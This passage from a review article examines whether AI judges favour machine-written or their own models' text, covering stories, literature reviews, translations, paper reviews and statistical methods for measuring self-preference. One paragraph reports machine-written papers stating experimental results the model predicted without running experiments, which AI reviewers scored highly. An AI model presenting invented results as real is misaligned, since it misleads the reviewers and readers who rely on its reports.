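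On average, editing made no detectable difference. On a five-point scale, edited posts scored 0.016 points higher for trustworthiness and 0.013 higher for transparency, and the confidence intervals rule out average effects much larger than 0.1 points in either direction. Readers were poor at recognising the edits. When asked afterwards, they judged authorship correctly 49% of the time, wrongly 38%, and otherwise said they didn't know.

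How the model edited a post affected ratings more than whether it edited the post at all. The plainest prompt, "Refine this post", produced the lowest ratings of the four, slightly but not significantly below the originals. Another prompt asked the model to adapt the post to LinkedIn and add an idea the author had not included. Those posts scored 0.23 points higher for trustworthiness and 0.24 higher for transparency than the refined ones. Only Claude's versions with an added idea scored significantly higher than the human originals on both measures.

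As in Pappalardo's study, new content raised the score more than polish did. But the LinkedIn study used only six original posts, and the prompt that added an idea also asked for a more engaging and exciting post, so the idea may not account for the whole gain. Participants also rated posts one at a time. They might have noticed the polish if they had seen the original and edited versions together, as Xu and colleagues' AI judges did with résumé summaries.

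## AI scores set beside the judgements of human readers

Joos and colleagues asked only people about the edited LinkedIn posts, so their results can't show whether an AI judge would have rated the edits higher. Other researchers have given people and AI judges the same human and machine texts without saying who wrote them. The AI judges usually favoured the machine text more than the people did, though how much that counts against the AI judges depends on who the people were and what they had to decide.

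### Short stories

In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026), people and an AI judge rated stories from 1 to 5 on creativity and ten related qualities. Users of a Reddit forum had written 100 of the stories in response to prompts. Five models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Mistral Large 3) had each written 20 stories for other prompts from the same forum.

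The judge was Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. It scored each of the 11 qualities in a separate query, because its scores had tended to rise and fall together when it gave them all at once. The table shows average scores for six of the qualities.

| Quality | People, human stories | People, machine stories | AI judge, human stories | AI judge, machine stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
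| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |
| Originality | 3.13 | 3.18 | 4.68 | 5.00 |
| Novelty | 3.03 | 3.18 | 4.20 | 4.90 |
| Fluency | 3.44 | 3.63 | 4.43 | 5.00 |
| Elaboration | 3.17 | 3.54 | 4.86 | 5.00 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |

Human readers gave the machine stories slightly higher average scores on every quality except surprise, but only the differences in elaboration and authenticity (a genuine and personal voice) were statistically significant. The AI judge, Llama, scored the machine stories significantly higher on all 11 qualities. Tutone and colleagues call this self-preference, but Llama wrote none of the stories, so it is better described as a shared preference for model text.

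The judge gave every machine story a 5, the top of the scale, on six qualities, including creativity. Because of this ceiling effect, its scores can't be used to find the most creative of the 100 machine stories. The ceiling also limits the measured gap between human and machine stories. The human stories averaged 4.90 for creativity, so the gap could be no larger than 0.10.

People's gap on creativity was almost the same, at 0.11. The judge's gap is statistically significant and people's is not because the judge's scores hardly varied. The standard errors give people's gap a plausible range of about −0.14 to 0.36, so people may have preferred the machine stories by more than the judge did. Novelty and fluency, where the human stories scored further below the maximum, provide better evidence that the judge's preference was stronger than people's. The judge's gap was 0.70 for novelty, against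 0.15 for people, and 0.57 for fluency, against 0.19.

The judge's scores for the human stories did vary, so Tutone and colleagues could check whether the judge ranked them as people did. They used Kendall's tau, which is the share of story pairs that the judge and the people put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A tau of 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. Tau was 0.31 for elaboration, 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise. Leaving ties aside, 0.23 means the judge and the people agreed on which story was more creative in about 62% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

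Some of this disagreement probably comes from noise in the human ratings. Stories had an average of only 2.2 ratings each, so a story's score depended heavily on who happened to read it, and even an ideal judge would have matched such scores poorly. The paper does not report how well the raters agreed with one another, which would have shown how high tau could have gone.

The judge also gave lower scores to stories with higher perplexity. This held for all 11 qualities, even novelty and originality, where unpredictable text might be expected to score higher. People showed the same tendency more weakly. The link also appeared among the human stories alone, so it can't be due only to pooling them with machine stories, which are usually more predictable and scored higher. This fits the idea that judges favour familiar text. It is unclear, though, whether perplexity reflected how familiar the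 text was to the judge, because one part of the paper says the judge was used to measure it and another says the smaller Llama 3 8B was.

The study used only one judge, Llama 3.3, so it can't show how common this preference is. Llama 3.3 is older than all five models that wrote the stories, and a newer judge might use more of the scale. The human raters may also have read the stories in a different language from the judge. About 91% of them were native Italian speakers, and the website offered every story in both Italian and English. Gemini 3 Pro had translated the human stories, so anyone who read them in Italian was rating a model's wording of a story written by a person. The translation could have hidden stylistic differences that were present in the English versions the judge scored.

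### Literature reviews

The human raters of the stories included professors, students and people outside universities. In *LitReview Arena* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 105 researchers compared literature reviews on topics within their own areas. Each saw two anonymous drafts side by side and chose the better starting point for research. They also compared the drafts' coverage, support for claims, structure and research suggestions.

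The researchers made about 3,000 judgements and preferred the human drafts. Machine drafts won 208 of the 904 decisive matches against human drafts, or 23%. Qwen3 235B, the main AI judge, then assessed 500 of the same comparisons. The table gives the overall ratings that Zhao and colleagues calculated from each set of choices.

| Writer | Experts | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1669 | 310 |
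| GPT-5.2 | 1449 | 2490 |
| Sonar Deep Research | 1286 | 2096 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1136 | 1068 |
| Qwen Deep Research | 1117 | 1370 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 874 | 761 |
| Qwen3 235B | 836 | 923 |
| Grok 4 | 799 | 521 |
| GLM 4.6 | 434 | 251 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 400 | 165 |

These are Elo ratings, in which only the difference between two writers matters:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) / 400))

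Every 400-point lead in rating multiplies the odds of winning a match by ten. In the experts' ratings, people are 220 points above GPT-5.2, so they should win about 78% of their matches against it. In the AI judge's ratings, people are 2,180 points below GPT-5.2, which implies odds of about 280,000 to 1 in the model's favour.

Five hundred comparisons are too few to measure such odds. Elo produces them because the rating gap grows without limit as one side's win rate approaches 100%. Winning 90% of matches corresponds to a lead of 382 points, 99% to 798 and 99.9% to 1,200. If one writer never loses, no finite rating fits the results, and the published number depends on how the calculation handles that case. Elo also multiplies odds across linked comparisons. If a judge prefers A to B by 99 to 1 and B to C by 99 to 1, the ratings imply that it prefers A to C by 9,801 to 1, even if it never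 compared A with C.

A judge that responds to the same small difference every time can therefore produce a huge gap. The size of the gap reflects how consistent the judge was, not how much worse it found the human drafts. The experts disagreed more often, which kept their ratings closer together.

The judge ranked people eighth of ten writers, above GLM 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so it did not prefer all machine text to human text. It put the nine machine writers in the same order as the experts did, except for two swapped pairs of neighbours. Based on the published ratings, the rank correlation between the judge and the experts is 0.97 for the machine writers alone and 0.64 with people included. Zhao and colleagues report 0.467, which these ratings do not reproduce. Nearly all the disagreement was about the human drafts, so a benchmark that compared only models would have missed it.

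Self-preference can explain very little of this. Both swaps moved a Qwen system up one place, which might reflect a slight preference for the judge's own model family, but GPT-5.2 gained the most. Zhao and colleagues think the judge mistook fluency typical of models for quality. The experts could also look up the cited papers, while the judge's prompt contained only the two drafts. That could explain a disagreement about coverage or support for claims, but it doesn't easily explain why the judge also ranked people eighth for structure, which can be assessed from the draft alone.

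With the same simple instructions, stronger models agreed more closely with the experts. The correlation was 0.77 for GPT-5.4 and 0.81 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. These figures don't show that either model ranked the human drafts first, because a judge that ordered all nine machine writers exactly as the experts did, but put human writers sixth, would have a correlation of 0.82.

### Literary translation

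*AI translation of literary texts is 'fine'* (Ferstler, Podoxin and colleagues, 2026) also found that readers preferred human work, but by a smaller margin. The researchers took the openings of 15 recent French, Polish and Japanese novels and compared the published English translations with ones by a system combining Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Fifteen keen readers each read both versions of two books, about 8,000 words at a time. After a day's break, they compared the versions again in passages of about 300 words.

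The readers chose the human translation in 522 of 772 passage comparisons, or 68%. When they judged whole excerpts, they chose it 19 times out of 30, which could be chance. The AI judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro using a question set called LiTransProQA, gave the machine translations an average score of 0.996 and the human ones 0.920. Its scores had a slight negative correlation with the readers' choices (tau = −0.12).

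The machine translations had an unfair advantage on this test because the system that produced them had used a modified version of the same questions to decide which passages to revise. Two other automatic scorers that the system had not used, COMETKiwi and MetricX-QE, also favoured the machine versions. However, both are trained specifically to score translations, so their scores are weak evidence about general-purpose AI judges. The readers and the judge also had somewhat different tasks, since LiTransProQA covers faithfulness to the original and the readers were judging how the English read.

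The readers' preference doesn't seem to come from recognising the human version, since they correctly identified the machine translation in only 17 of 30 comparisons. But in 28 they believed the version they preferred was the human one. They may have taken good writing as a sign of a human translator, or favoured a text because they thought a person had written it.

An older study, *How Good Are LLMs for Literary Translation, Really?* (Zhang, Zhao and Eger, 2024), shows how much results can depend on how evaluators are asked to judge. It compared published human translations with those of the best machine systems of the time, including GPT-4o and Google Translate. The table shows how often each kind of evaluator preferred the human translation.

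| Evaluator and method | Human translation preferred |
|---|---|
| Professional translators, scores from 0 to 6 | 94% |
| Students, choosing the best and worst | 82% |
| Students, counting errors | 43% |
| Students, scores from 0 to 6 | 43% |
| GPT-4o mini, counting errors | 10% |

The students preferred the human translation about twice as often when choosing the best and worst versions as when scoring each one, although the best-and-worst method covered only a sample of the passages. Comparing AI scores with student scores would have shown a gap of about 33 points, and comparing them with the professionals a gap of 85. *Hard to Translate, Harder to Detect* (2026) notes that agreement between AI judges and people on translation still varies widely with the scoring scheme, the languages and the kind of text.

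Zhang and colleagues assumed, rather than tested, that experienced translators were better than the machines, and considered a method adequate if it agreed with that ranking. The assumption was reasonable for the systems of 2024, but the figures therefore aren't independent evidence that the professionals were right. There were also only four professionals. GPT-4o mini's low figure may partly reflect a preference for GPT-4o, a model from the same family, though GPT-4o mini also rated Google Translate above the human translations.

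### Conference papers and student essays

An apparent preference for machine text can disappear when researchers account for quality. Sharma, Joachims and Dean (*Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, 2026) analysed more than 125,000 paper-review pairs from major AI conferences. They used word frequencies to estimate which papers and reviews a model had helped to write.

At ICLR, one of the conferences, papers without detectable AI help averaged 5.12 from unassisted reviewers and 5.37 from AI-assisted ones, a rise of 0.25. Papers written with AI help rose by 0.63, from 4.15 to 4.78. Both groups of reviewers rated the AI-assisted papers lower than the others, and Sharma and colleagues found that the AI-assisted reviewers were more lenient towards weak papers, whoever wrote them. That leniency, rather than favouritism, appears to explain the extra 0.38.

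Suppose AI reviewers add 0.8 points to weak papers and 0.1 to strong ones. If 20% of human papers are weak, their average rise is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.24. If 70% of AI-assisted papers are weak, their average rise is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.59. The reviewers would then appear to favour AI-assisted papers even though they don't respond to AI help.

Many of these reviewers were people who may have used a model only to polish their wording, so this does not directly test AI judges. Sharma and colleagues also generated reviews entirely with a model, and these hardly distinguished good papers from weak ones. Such leniency could narrow the gap between good human text and weaker machine text but not reverse it, so it can't explain why Qwen put the human literature reviews near the bottom.

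Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) found in *LLM-REVal* that AI reviewers favoured machine-written papers. They took 100 papers submitted to ICLR and had DeepSeek models write papers on the same topics. GPT-5.5, acting as the reviewer, gave the machine-written papers higher scores than the ICLR papers, as did DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Human reviewers did not share the preference.

The machine papers also reported results that the model had predicted without running the experiments. The researchers capped the claimed improvements at those in the matching human papers, so that invented gains would not decide the scores. Even so, a reviewer that can't tell real experimental results from plausible predictions has a serious weakness, whichever writing style it favours.

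In an earlier test on human papers alone, GPT-5.5's scores correctly predicted 80% of acceptance decisions. Qwen had ranked machine-written literature reviews well. In both studies, the problem appeared only when the judge compared human with machine text, so a judge that does well on either kind alone may still compare the two unfairly.

Trained essay raters also give machine text good scores. In *AI-generated Essays* (2024), expert raters for the GRE, a US graduate admissions test, scored essays by several models on the exam's usual scale from 0 to 6, without knowing that any were machine-written. The averages were between 4 and 5, which the scoring guide describes as competent to generally thoughtful and well developed. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) cites evidence that AI graders favour GPT-written essays over human ones. A high mark from an AI grader might therefore reflect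 bias, or it might be the mark a trained rater would have given.

### Experts and ordinary readers

When experts and ordinary readers disagree, an AI judge that prefers machine text can appear biased when compared with one group and fair when compared with the other. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) reports a study in which 28 readers trained in creative writing and 516 college-educated general readers compared excerpts by expert writers with excerpts by models prompted to imitate an author's style. On writing quality, the trained readers preferred the human text by roughly eight to one, while the general readers preferred the machine text.

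*The Reader is the Metric* (2025) reports that ordinary readers have often preferred AI-generated texts, in one case even to work by Shakespeare, while critics ranked stories by the novelist Patricio Pron above GPT-4's. Whether a study finds a gap between AI judges and people, and how large it is, may therefore depend partly on whom the researchers recruited. Laurito and colleagues had research assistants judge products, abstracts and films, and shoppers, scientists or film critics might have given different baselines.

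The trained readers also agreed with one another much more than the general readers did. Their kappa for writing quality, which like Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.41, against 0.08 for the general readers. This suggests the experts were responding to something they could all see, but it doesn't prove they were responding to quality, because people with similar training may have learned the same tastes. Zhao and colleagues similarly worry that their own experts' preferences might reward familiar ways of writing and fashionable topics.

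Which group should count depends on what the text is for. Researchers are the right judges of a literature review meant to help them start a project, and their strong preference for human drafts is good evidence that Qwen got those comparisons wrong. For a novel in translation, the ordinary reader's enjoyment matters, but readers who don't know the original language can't tell whether the translator has changed the story. Readers also disagree about which version they enjoy more. In Ferstler and colleagues' study, the two readers of each book preferred the same version overall for only six of the 15 books.

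The question in *LitReview Arena* that comes closest to having a right answer is whether the cited papers support a draft's claims. Yet pairs of experts agreed on it only 56% of the time, while the AI judges Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.2 agreed with each other 75% of the time. These agreement rates don't show which judgements were right, but checking the citations one by one could.

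## Measuring whether a judge favours its own model

In many of the comparisons with human readers, the AI judge had written none of the texts, so self-preference cannot explain its scores. When other researchers have had models judge their own output, the models have often rated it highly. A high rating alone is weak evidence of favouritism, because a model that writes well should rate its own text highly.

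Ansari and colleagues' study of medical answers shows that a judge's raw preference for its own answers can overstate or understate its favouritism. Eight recent models each answered 620 questions from practising doctors, then ranked all eight answers to each question without knowing which model had written them. Claude Opus 5 placed its own answer above 99.4% of the competing answers, but the eight judges as a group also ranked Opus first by a wide margin. Qwen 3.5 122B placed its own answer above only 30.2% of the competing answers, but it still ranked that answer higher than the other judges did.

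### Several writers and several judges

Żatuchin looked for self-preference in the results of Laurito and colleagues, which form three tables, one each for products, abstracts and films. Each table has 25 cells, and in five of them the judge and the writer are the same model.

Żatuchin compared the average of those five cells with the average of the other 20. For products, judges chose the machine text over the human text 78.8% of the time when their own model had written it, and 77.5% when another model had. The difference, γ in the equation for such tables, was 1.3 percentage points. It was −1.0 points for abstracts, 5.4 for films and 1.9 for the three tables together.

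Żatuchin used a permutation test to see whether chance could produce such differences. Five judges can be paired one-to-one with five writers in 120 ways, and only one of these pairs every judge with its own model. If judges don't favour their own model's text, that true pairing should not stand out from the other 119. On products, 29 of the 120 pairings gave a difference at least as large as the true one (p = 0.24). For the three tables together, 17 did (p = 0.14). The judge that most favoured a model's text was that model itself in only four of 15 cases, and chance alone would produce about three.

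The cell is a safer unit of evidence than the individual choice, because choices within a cell share quirks, such as GPT-3.5's unstable verdicts on film summaries. On films, the variance between cells was about seven times what random variation in the choices would produce. When Żatuchin instead treated each choice as separate evidence, the answer changed to highly significant self-preference.

The null result means little if the test could not have found self-preference, so Żatuchin added artificial self-preference to simulated versions of the tables and counted how often the test detected it. With all three tables together, the test would detect a premium of 3.4 points 80% of the time. The tables are therefore good evidence against a premium of five points, but not against one of two points. Even five points would be small compared with the judges' shared preference for GPT-4's product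 descriptions.

To find a smaller premium, a future study would do better to add models than to collect more choices from the same ones. The reason is in the formula for the standard error:

standard error of γ = √((s² + p(1 − p)/n) / (k − 1))

Here k is the number of models, n is the number of choices per cell, p is the typical share of choices that go to the machine text, and s is the size of the quirks that make cells differ. Collecting more choices per cell shrinks only the term with n. With s at 3.7 points and p at 70%, five models and 200 choices per cell give a standard error of 2.5 points. Raising n to 3,000 lowers the error to 1.9 points but takes 75,000 choices in total. Using eight models with 200 choices per cell also lowers it to 1.9 points and takes only 12,800.

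Position bias could hide self-preference if it affected judges more when they read their own text, as happened with Llama 3.1 70B. Order decided 72% of Llama's verdicts on its own product descriptions, against an average of 26% in the cells Żatuchin compared it with. Llama's preference for its own text therefore looked 19.5 points weaker than the preferences in those cells, but it was 1.9 points stronger on pairs where order made no difference. Mixtral showed the opposite pattern, with an apparent lead of 12.1 points that shrank to 0.2. Across the four comparisons that the records allowed, the errors cancelled out, so the average barely changed when Żatuchin removed the pairs decided by order.

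Żatuchin runs Rankfor.AI, which sells measurements of how AI systems describe brands, and the paper discloses this business interest in the answer. If models all favour the same style, a brand can write one text for all of them, but if each favours its own, text that suits one will do worse with the others. Anyone can recompute the paper's results from Laurito and colleagues' public data.

### Own style or own beliefs

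Żatuchin ran the same test on a table from *Blinded by Generated Contexts* (2024), by Tan and colleagues, and found a much larger premium of 14.8 points. Four models had each answered questions using two passages, one retrieved and one written by a model. The table records how strongly each model favoured the model-written passage. With four models there are only 24 possible matchings, and the true one gave the largest difference (p = 1/24 = 0.04).

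This premium probably doesn't measure a preference for the model's own style. When a model writes a passage to answer a question, the passage contains the answer the model would already give. A model that relies on its own passage may therefore do so because the content matches its answer, whatever the style. Laurito and colleagues' product descriptions all drew on the same facts, so a judge had little to agree or disagree with. The own-model premium was largest for films, whose plots the models had to recall. That result fits the same explanation, though the film premium could be chance (p = 0.07).

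Ansari and colleagues' results may have a similar cause. The table compares three ways of measuring self-preference in their study. The scores are averages over five criteria, each marked from 0 to 5.

| Judge | Competitors ranked below own answer | Places above other judges' ranking | Points above other judges' score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.5% | 2.94 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 93.7% | 2.22 | −0.75 |
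| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 73.7% | 1.24 | 0.67 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.4% | 0.97 | 0.02 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 30.2% | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.8% | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.8% | 0.65 | −0.09 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 18.8% | 0.32 | 0.00 |

All eight judges ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by an average of 1.22 places out of a possible seven. Scores can hide this preference because some judges mark more strictly than others. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did but ranked them 2.22 places higher, most likely because it gives low marks to all answers. Strictness doesn't affect ranks, because every judge assigns the same eight places.

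The ranks are strong evidence that these models favour their own answers, but not that they do so unfairly. Medical answers differ in content as well as style. A model that rates one treatment best will recommend it and will then rank other answers that recommend it above those that don't, and it could be right about the treatment. Ansari and colleagues have not completed their physician review, so there is no outside standard for checking whether the models' preference is fair.

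### Comparing the judge with an outside standard

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, used other models as the standard. The judge compares its own answers with a rival's, and three unrelated models compare the same pairs. Their combined verdict is the gold judgement, and the measure of bias is the DBG score:

DBG = share of pairs where the judge picks its own answer − share where the gold judges pick it

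Qwen2.5 72B chose its own answers over those of Llama 3.1 70B 52.3% of the time. The gold judges chose Qwen's answers 54.5% of the time, so Qwen's DBG score is 52.3 − 54.5 = −2.2 points and, if anything, Qwen undervalued its own answers. Llama, judging the same pairs, chose Qwen's answers 50.0% of the time, so comparing only Qwen and Llama would suggest that Qwen slightly favours itself.

The gold judges were GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. To test them, Chen, Wang and colleagues had people compare 100 pairs of answers by two Llama models. People preferred the larger model's answer in 63 pairs and the gold judges preferred it in 66, but the people and the gold judges agreed on the winner in only 74 pairs. The gold judgement therefore estimates an overall win rate better than it decides individual pairs.

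Small models had by far the highest scores. Qwen2.5 0.5B had a DBG score of 41.7 points against Llama 3.1 70B, while Qwen2.5 14B had only 2.1. But a weak judge can get a high score by guessing. Suppose the gold judges choose a weak model's answer in 8% of pairs. If that model cannot tell good answers from bad and guesses, it will choose its own answer in about 50% of pairs, giving it a DBG score of 42 points even though it has no preference for its own text.

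*Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) also uses a third party's labels, in a statistical model that adjusts for the quality of each answer. Any estimate of self-preference that relies on such labels is only as accurate as the labels themselves.

Tasks with checkable answers give a firmer standard. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) had 11 models compare their own answers with those of seven others on maths problems, factual questions and coding tasks. The better a model was at a task, the more often it chose its own answers, and most of this preference was justified. When exactly one answer in a pair was correct and the judge chose its own, Qwen2.5 72B and the best 70B Llama model were right about 97% and 95% of the time on maths, and between 81% and 89% of the time on factual questions and code.

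The same models did badly on the few problems they had got wrong. When Qwen2.5 72B's own maths answer was wrong and the other answer was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time. Both results can be true because strong models are seldom wrong. Suppose a judge's answer is the correct one in 95 of 100 pairs, and the judge chooses its own answer in 94 of those 95 and in four of the other five. It is then right in 94 of the 98 pairs where it chose its own answer, or 96%, even though it chose its own answer in 80% of the pairs where that answer was wrong.

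### How judges treat other models' mistakes

A judge may choose its own wrong answer without favouring itself. A model that got a problem wrong may get it wrong again when judging, and then choose the wrong answer regardless of who wrote it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) designed a test based on this possibility in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*

They started with questions on which the judge's own answer had lost to a reference answer, according to an answer key or a panel of neutral models. They then found another model whose answer had lost to the same reference, and put it in place of the judge's answer. The measure is the difference in how likely the judge was to vote for each:

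excess = P(votes for its own losing answer) − P(votes for another model's losing answer)

On maths problems, Qwen2.5 72B voted for its own losing answers with an average probability of 54.1%, compared with 34.1% for other models' losing answers to the same questions. Only the 20.0-point difference can be self-preference. The table shows this and other results.

| Judge | Task | Votes for own losing answers | Excess in points |
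|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | Maths | 54.1% | 20.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Maths | 30.6% | −5.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Factual questions | 65.4% | 23.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Chatbot answers | 43.5% | 22.9 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | Chatbot answers | 49.8% | −0.2 |
| GPT-4 | News summaries | 49.2% | −17.8 |

Qwen2.5 0.5B had one of the highest DBG scores in Chen, Wang and colleagues' study. In this test, it voted for losing answers about half the time regardless of who wrote them, so it was probably guessing. GPT-4 voted for its own losing summaries less often than for other models' losing summaries. This is more surprising, because an influential 2024 study by Panickssery, Bowman and Feng had used news summaries to argue that GPT-4 favours its own work.

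Roytburg and colleagues repeated four earlier experiments with 16 judges, nine datasets and 37,448 evaluation pairs. Only 51% of the earlier findings remained statistically significant. On average, about a tenth of the measured self-preference exceeded the control, and this excess was concentrated in larger models. That is compatible with Chen, Wang and colleagues' finding that larger models have lower DBG scores, because the DBG score covers all of a model's answers, while this test covers only those that lost. A large model can judge fairly overall and still favour its own answers in the rare cases where they are wrong.

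The control may subtract out any preference the judge has for its own model family, because some of the substitute answers may have come from that family. The substitutes also only had to lose, as the judge's answer did, and one losing answer can be much better than another. As a check, Roytburg and colleagues used only substitutes that gave the same wrong answer as the judge, and got similar but noisier results. Some samples are also small, such as the 20 wrong answers behind Qwen2.5 72B's maths figure.

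The same question applies to Pombal and colleagues' ratio, which compares how often a judge wrongly passes its own failures with how often it wrongly passes those of unrelated models. For simple checkable instructions, such as avoiding commas, 11 of 12 judges had ratios above 1, but most were close to 1 and few differed significantly from 1. The ratios were higher for code, where each rubric item was a test the program had to pass. They were 1.78 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 5.97 for OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b and 20.15 for GPT-5.

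GPT-5 could have got this figure without passing most of its own bad code. It was the most accurate of the 12 judges, with 97% of its verdicts correct. When a judge rarely makes mistakes about other models' code, even a modest error rate on its own code gives a very large ratio. If it wrongly passed 1% of other models' failures and 20% of its own, the ratio would be 20. GPT-5 may also have misread some problems when writing the code, then misread them again when judging it. Pombal and colleagues report that the bias remains after controlling for difficulty, but a problem can be hard for one model in particular. A more direct test would be to have GPT-5 judge other models' failures on the problems it had failed itself.

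### Pairs of equal quality

In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to hold quality constant instead of adjusting for it. Twenty models answered 100 everyday requests, such as how to clean a showerhead. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every answer from 0 to 10, and two answers counted as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 points. Each of the 20 models then compared its own answers with equal ones by other models, seeing each pair in both orders.

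The researchers counted how often a model, acting as judge, chose its own answer both times. They then subtracted a baseline, which was how often the same judge chose a designated answer both times in pairs of equal answers by two other models. LongCat-Flash-Chat, a model from the Chinese company Meituan, chose its own answers in 74.1% of pairs against a baseline of 43.4%, a bias of +30.7 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in 19.3% against a baseline of 42.2%, a bias of −22.9 points. Eight models favoured themselves, nine favoured others, and three had a bias close to zero.

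Yang and colleagues intended the baseline to remove general preferences for things like style and length, but it can't do this fully. Each pair in the baseline is counted twice, with each answer as the designated one in turn, so the baseline is about half the share of pairs on which the judge made the same choice in both orders. LongCat's 43.4% means it was consistent on about 87% of pairs. This corrects for position bias but not for how appealing LongCat's own answers are. If most judges like them for reasons the two scorers missed, LongCat would choose them often without any self-preference. Similarly, Claude's answers could have had a style that most judges disliked. Having the other 19 models judge the same pairs, as in a crossed design, would separate these explanations.

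It is also uncertain how equal the pairs were. Three human experts grouped 1,000 of the answers by quality, and their groupings agreed with the automatic method on 79.8% of pairs. This is a good result because the researchers deliberately chose hard cases, but some pairs may still have differed in quality. The method still shows that self-preference is not universal. Most of the judges that scored below zero were significantly below it, and the DBG score and Roytburg and colleagues' test also gave some negative results.

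### Accepting corrections

Guey and Bougault (2026) tested whether models resist corrections to their own writing in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*. They gave four mid-sized models writing tasks with checkable requirements and collected drafts that failed one. For each of 85 drafts, they found an edit that an automatic checker confirmed would fix the failure without causing another. The model that wrote the draft then accepted or rejected the edit in the same conversation, and a different model, seeing the draft for the first time, also accepted or rejected the edit. Neither model was shown the checker's results.

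In Guey and Bougault's experiment, models rejected 15.3% of the good edits to their own drafts, while other models rejected 20.4%. The difference of −5.1 points is the opposite of what self-preference would produce, but it could easily be chance (95% confidence interval −12.9 to 2.7). The four models rejected edits to their own drafts at similar rates, between 14% and 18%. The other models' rates ranged from 9% to 44%, so the result depends heavily on which model is used for comparison. The experiment does not rule out effects smaller than about 13 points.

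The task may also have left little room for self-preference, because a missing word or a stray comma is easy to recognise as a mistake and fixing it barely changes the style. A model might still favour its own draft over an edit that changed the tone.

### Models from the same family

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges favour answers from their own model family. It used four families of open-weight models, and no judge assessed its own output. For each of 194 prompts, the judges compared answers from every pair of families in both orders, making 9,312 judgements in total.

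Each figure in the table is the share of comparisons that a family's answers won, counting reversed verdicts as half a win. The last column uses the same results to calculate the misleading alternative, which compares a judge's support for its own family with its support for the other three.

| Family | Own-family judge | Other three judges | Family preference in points | Misleading alternative |
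|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 | 5.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 | 16.0 |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 | −0.4 |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 | 5.6 |

By the better measure, Qwen and Yi have the same family preference, and the average family preference was 6.7 points. The alternative measure makes Qwen look strongly biased and Yi unbiased because Qwen wrote the best answers in the panel and Yi the worst. Across the four families, the alternative measure had a correlation of 0.95 with answer quality.

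This average may understate the preference, because swapping the order of the answers reversed the verdict on 55.4% of pairs, and every reversal counts as a tie. Gemma's verdicts reversed on 78.8% of pairs, more than inconsistent judgement about content can easily explain. If a judge picks the answer it prefers with probability p each time, its two verdicts conflict with probability 2p(1 − p), which is never more than 50%. If it ignores content and picks the first answer with probability q, they conflict with probability q² + (1 − q)². Gemma's rate corresponds to a q of about 0.88. On pairs where the judge chose the same answer both times, the family preference was 21.1 points, but judges that reversed less often count for more in this figure, so it isn't a corrected estimate for the whole panel.

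Differences in answer quality seem unlikely to explain the family preference. Two people compared 400 pairs of answers without knowing which models had written them, and agreed with each other on 266. Adding their verdicts to the analysis left the preference almost unchanged. The size of the effect is less certain. It fell from 6.7 points to 3.7 when Awuni and colleagues removed Qwen as a judge, and ranged from 3.9 to 23.1 across 72 other ways of running the analysis.

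In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026) measured whether AI judges favour their own answers and those of siblings, meaning other models from the same family. Five models answered 3,800 medical questions, and nine models marked each answer correct or incorrect. The researchers compared each judge's marks with the average marks that judges from other families gave the same answers. Four of the five models that marked their own answers marked them correct more often than judges from other families did, by 7.9 to 16.3 points. The fifth, Qwen3-4B, was 4.4 points harsher on its own answers. Judges favoured a sibling's answers in five of six cases, by 4.0 to 11.5 points. In the sixth, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was 6.2 points harsher on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

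However, this comparison does not distinguish a judge that favours its own model from a judge that is lenient towards all models. To separate the two, one could compare how each judge marked unrelated models' answers. Philipp and colleagues had doctors' verdicts on 98% of the answers, so they could have checked whether a judge's generous marks were mistakes. They used those verdicts to measure each judge's overall accuracy, but not as the baseline for bias.

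Żatuchin found no sign in Laurito and colleagues' tables that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 favoured each other's text. But one pair of models is too little evidence to rule out a preference for related models' text as large as the one Awuni and colleagues found.

Ansari and colleagues' newer models came in four families of two. Judges ranked their own family's answers 1.27 places higher than unrelated judges did, but this average includes each judge's ranking of its own answer. Ansari and colleagues say they can't separate family preference from self-preference, but their two averages together give an estimate. Let s be how many places higher a judge ranks its own answer than unrelated judges do, and f the same for its sibling's answer. The family figure is the average of the two:

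(s + f)/2 = 1.27

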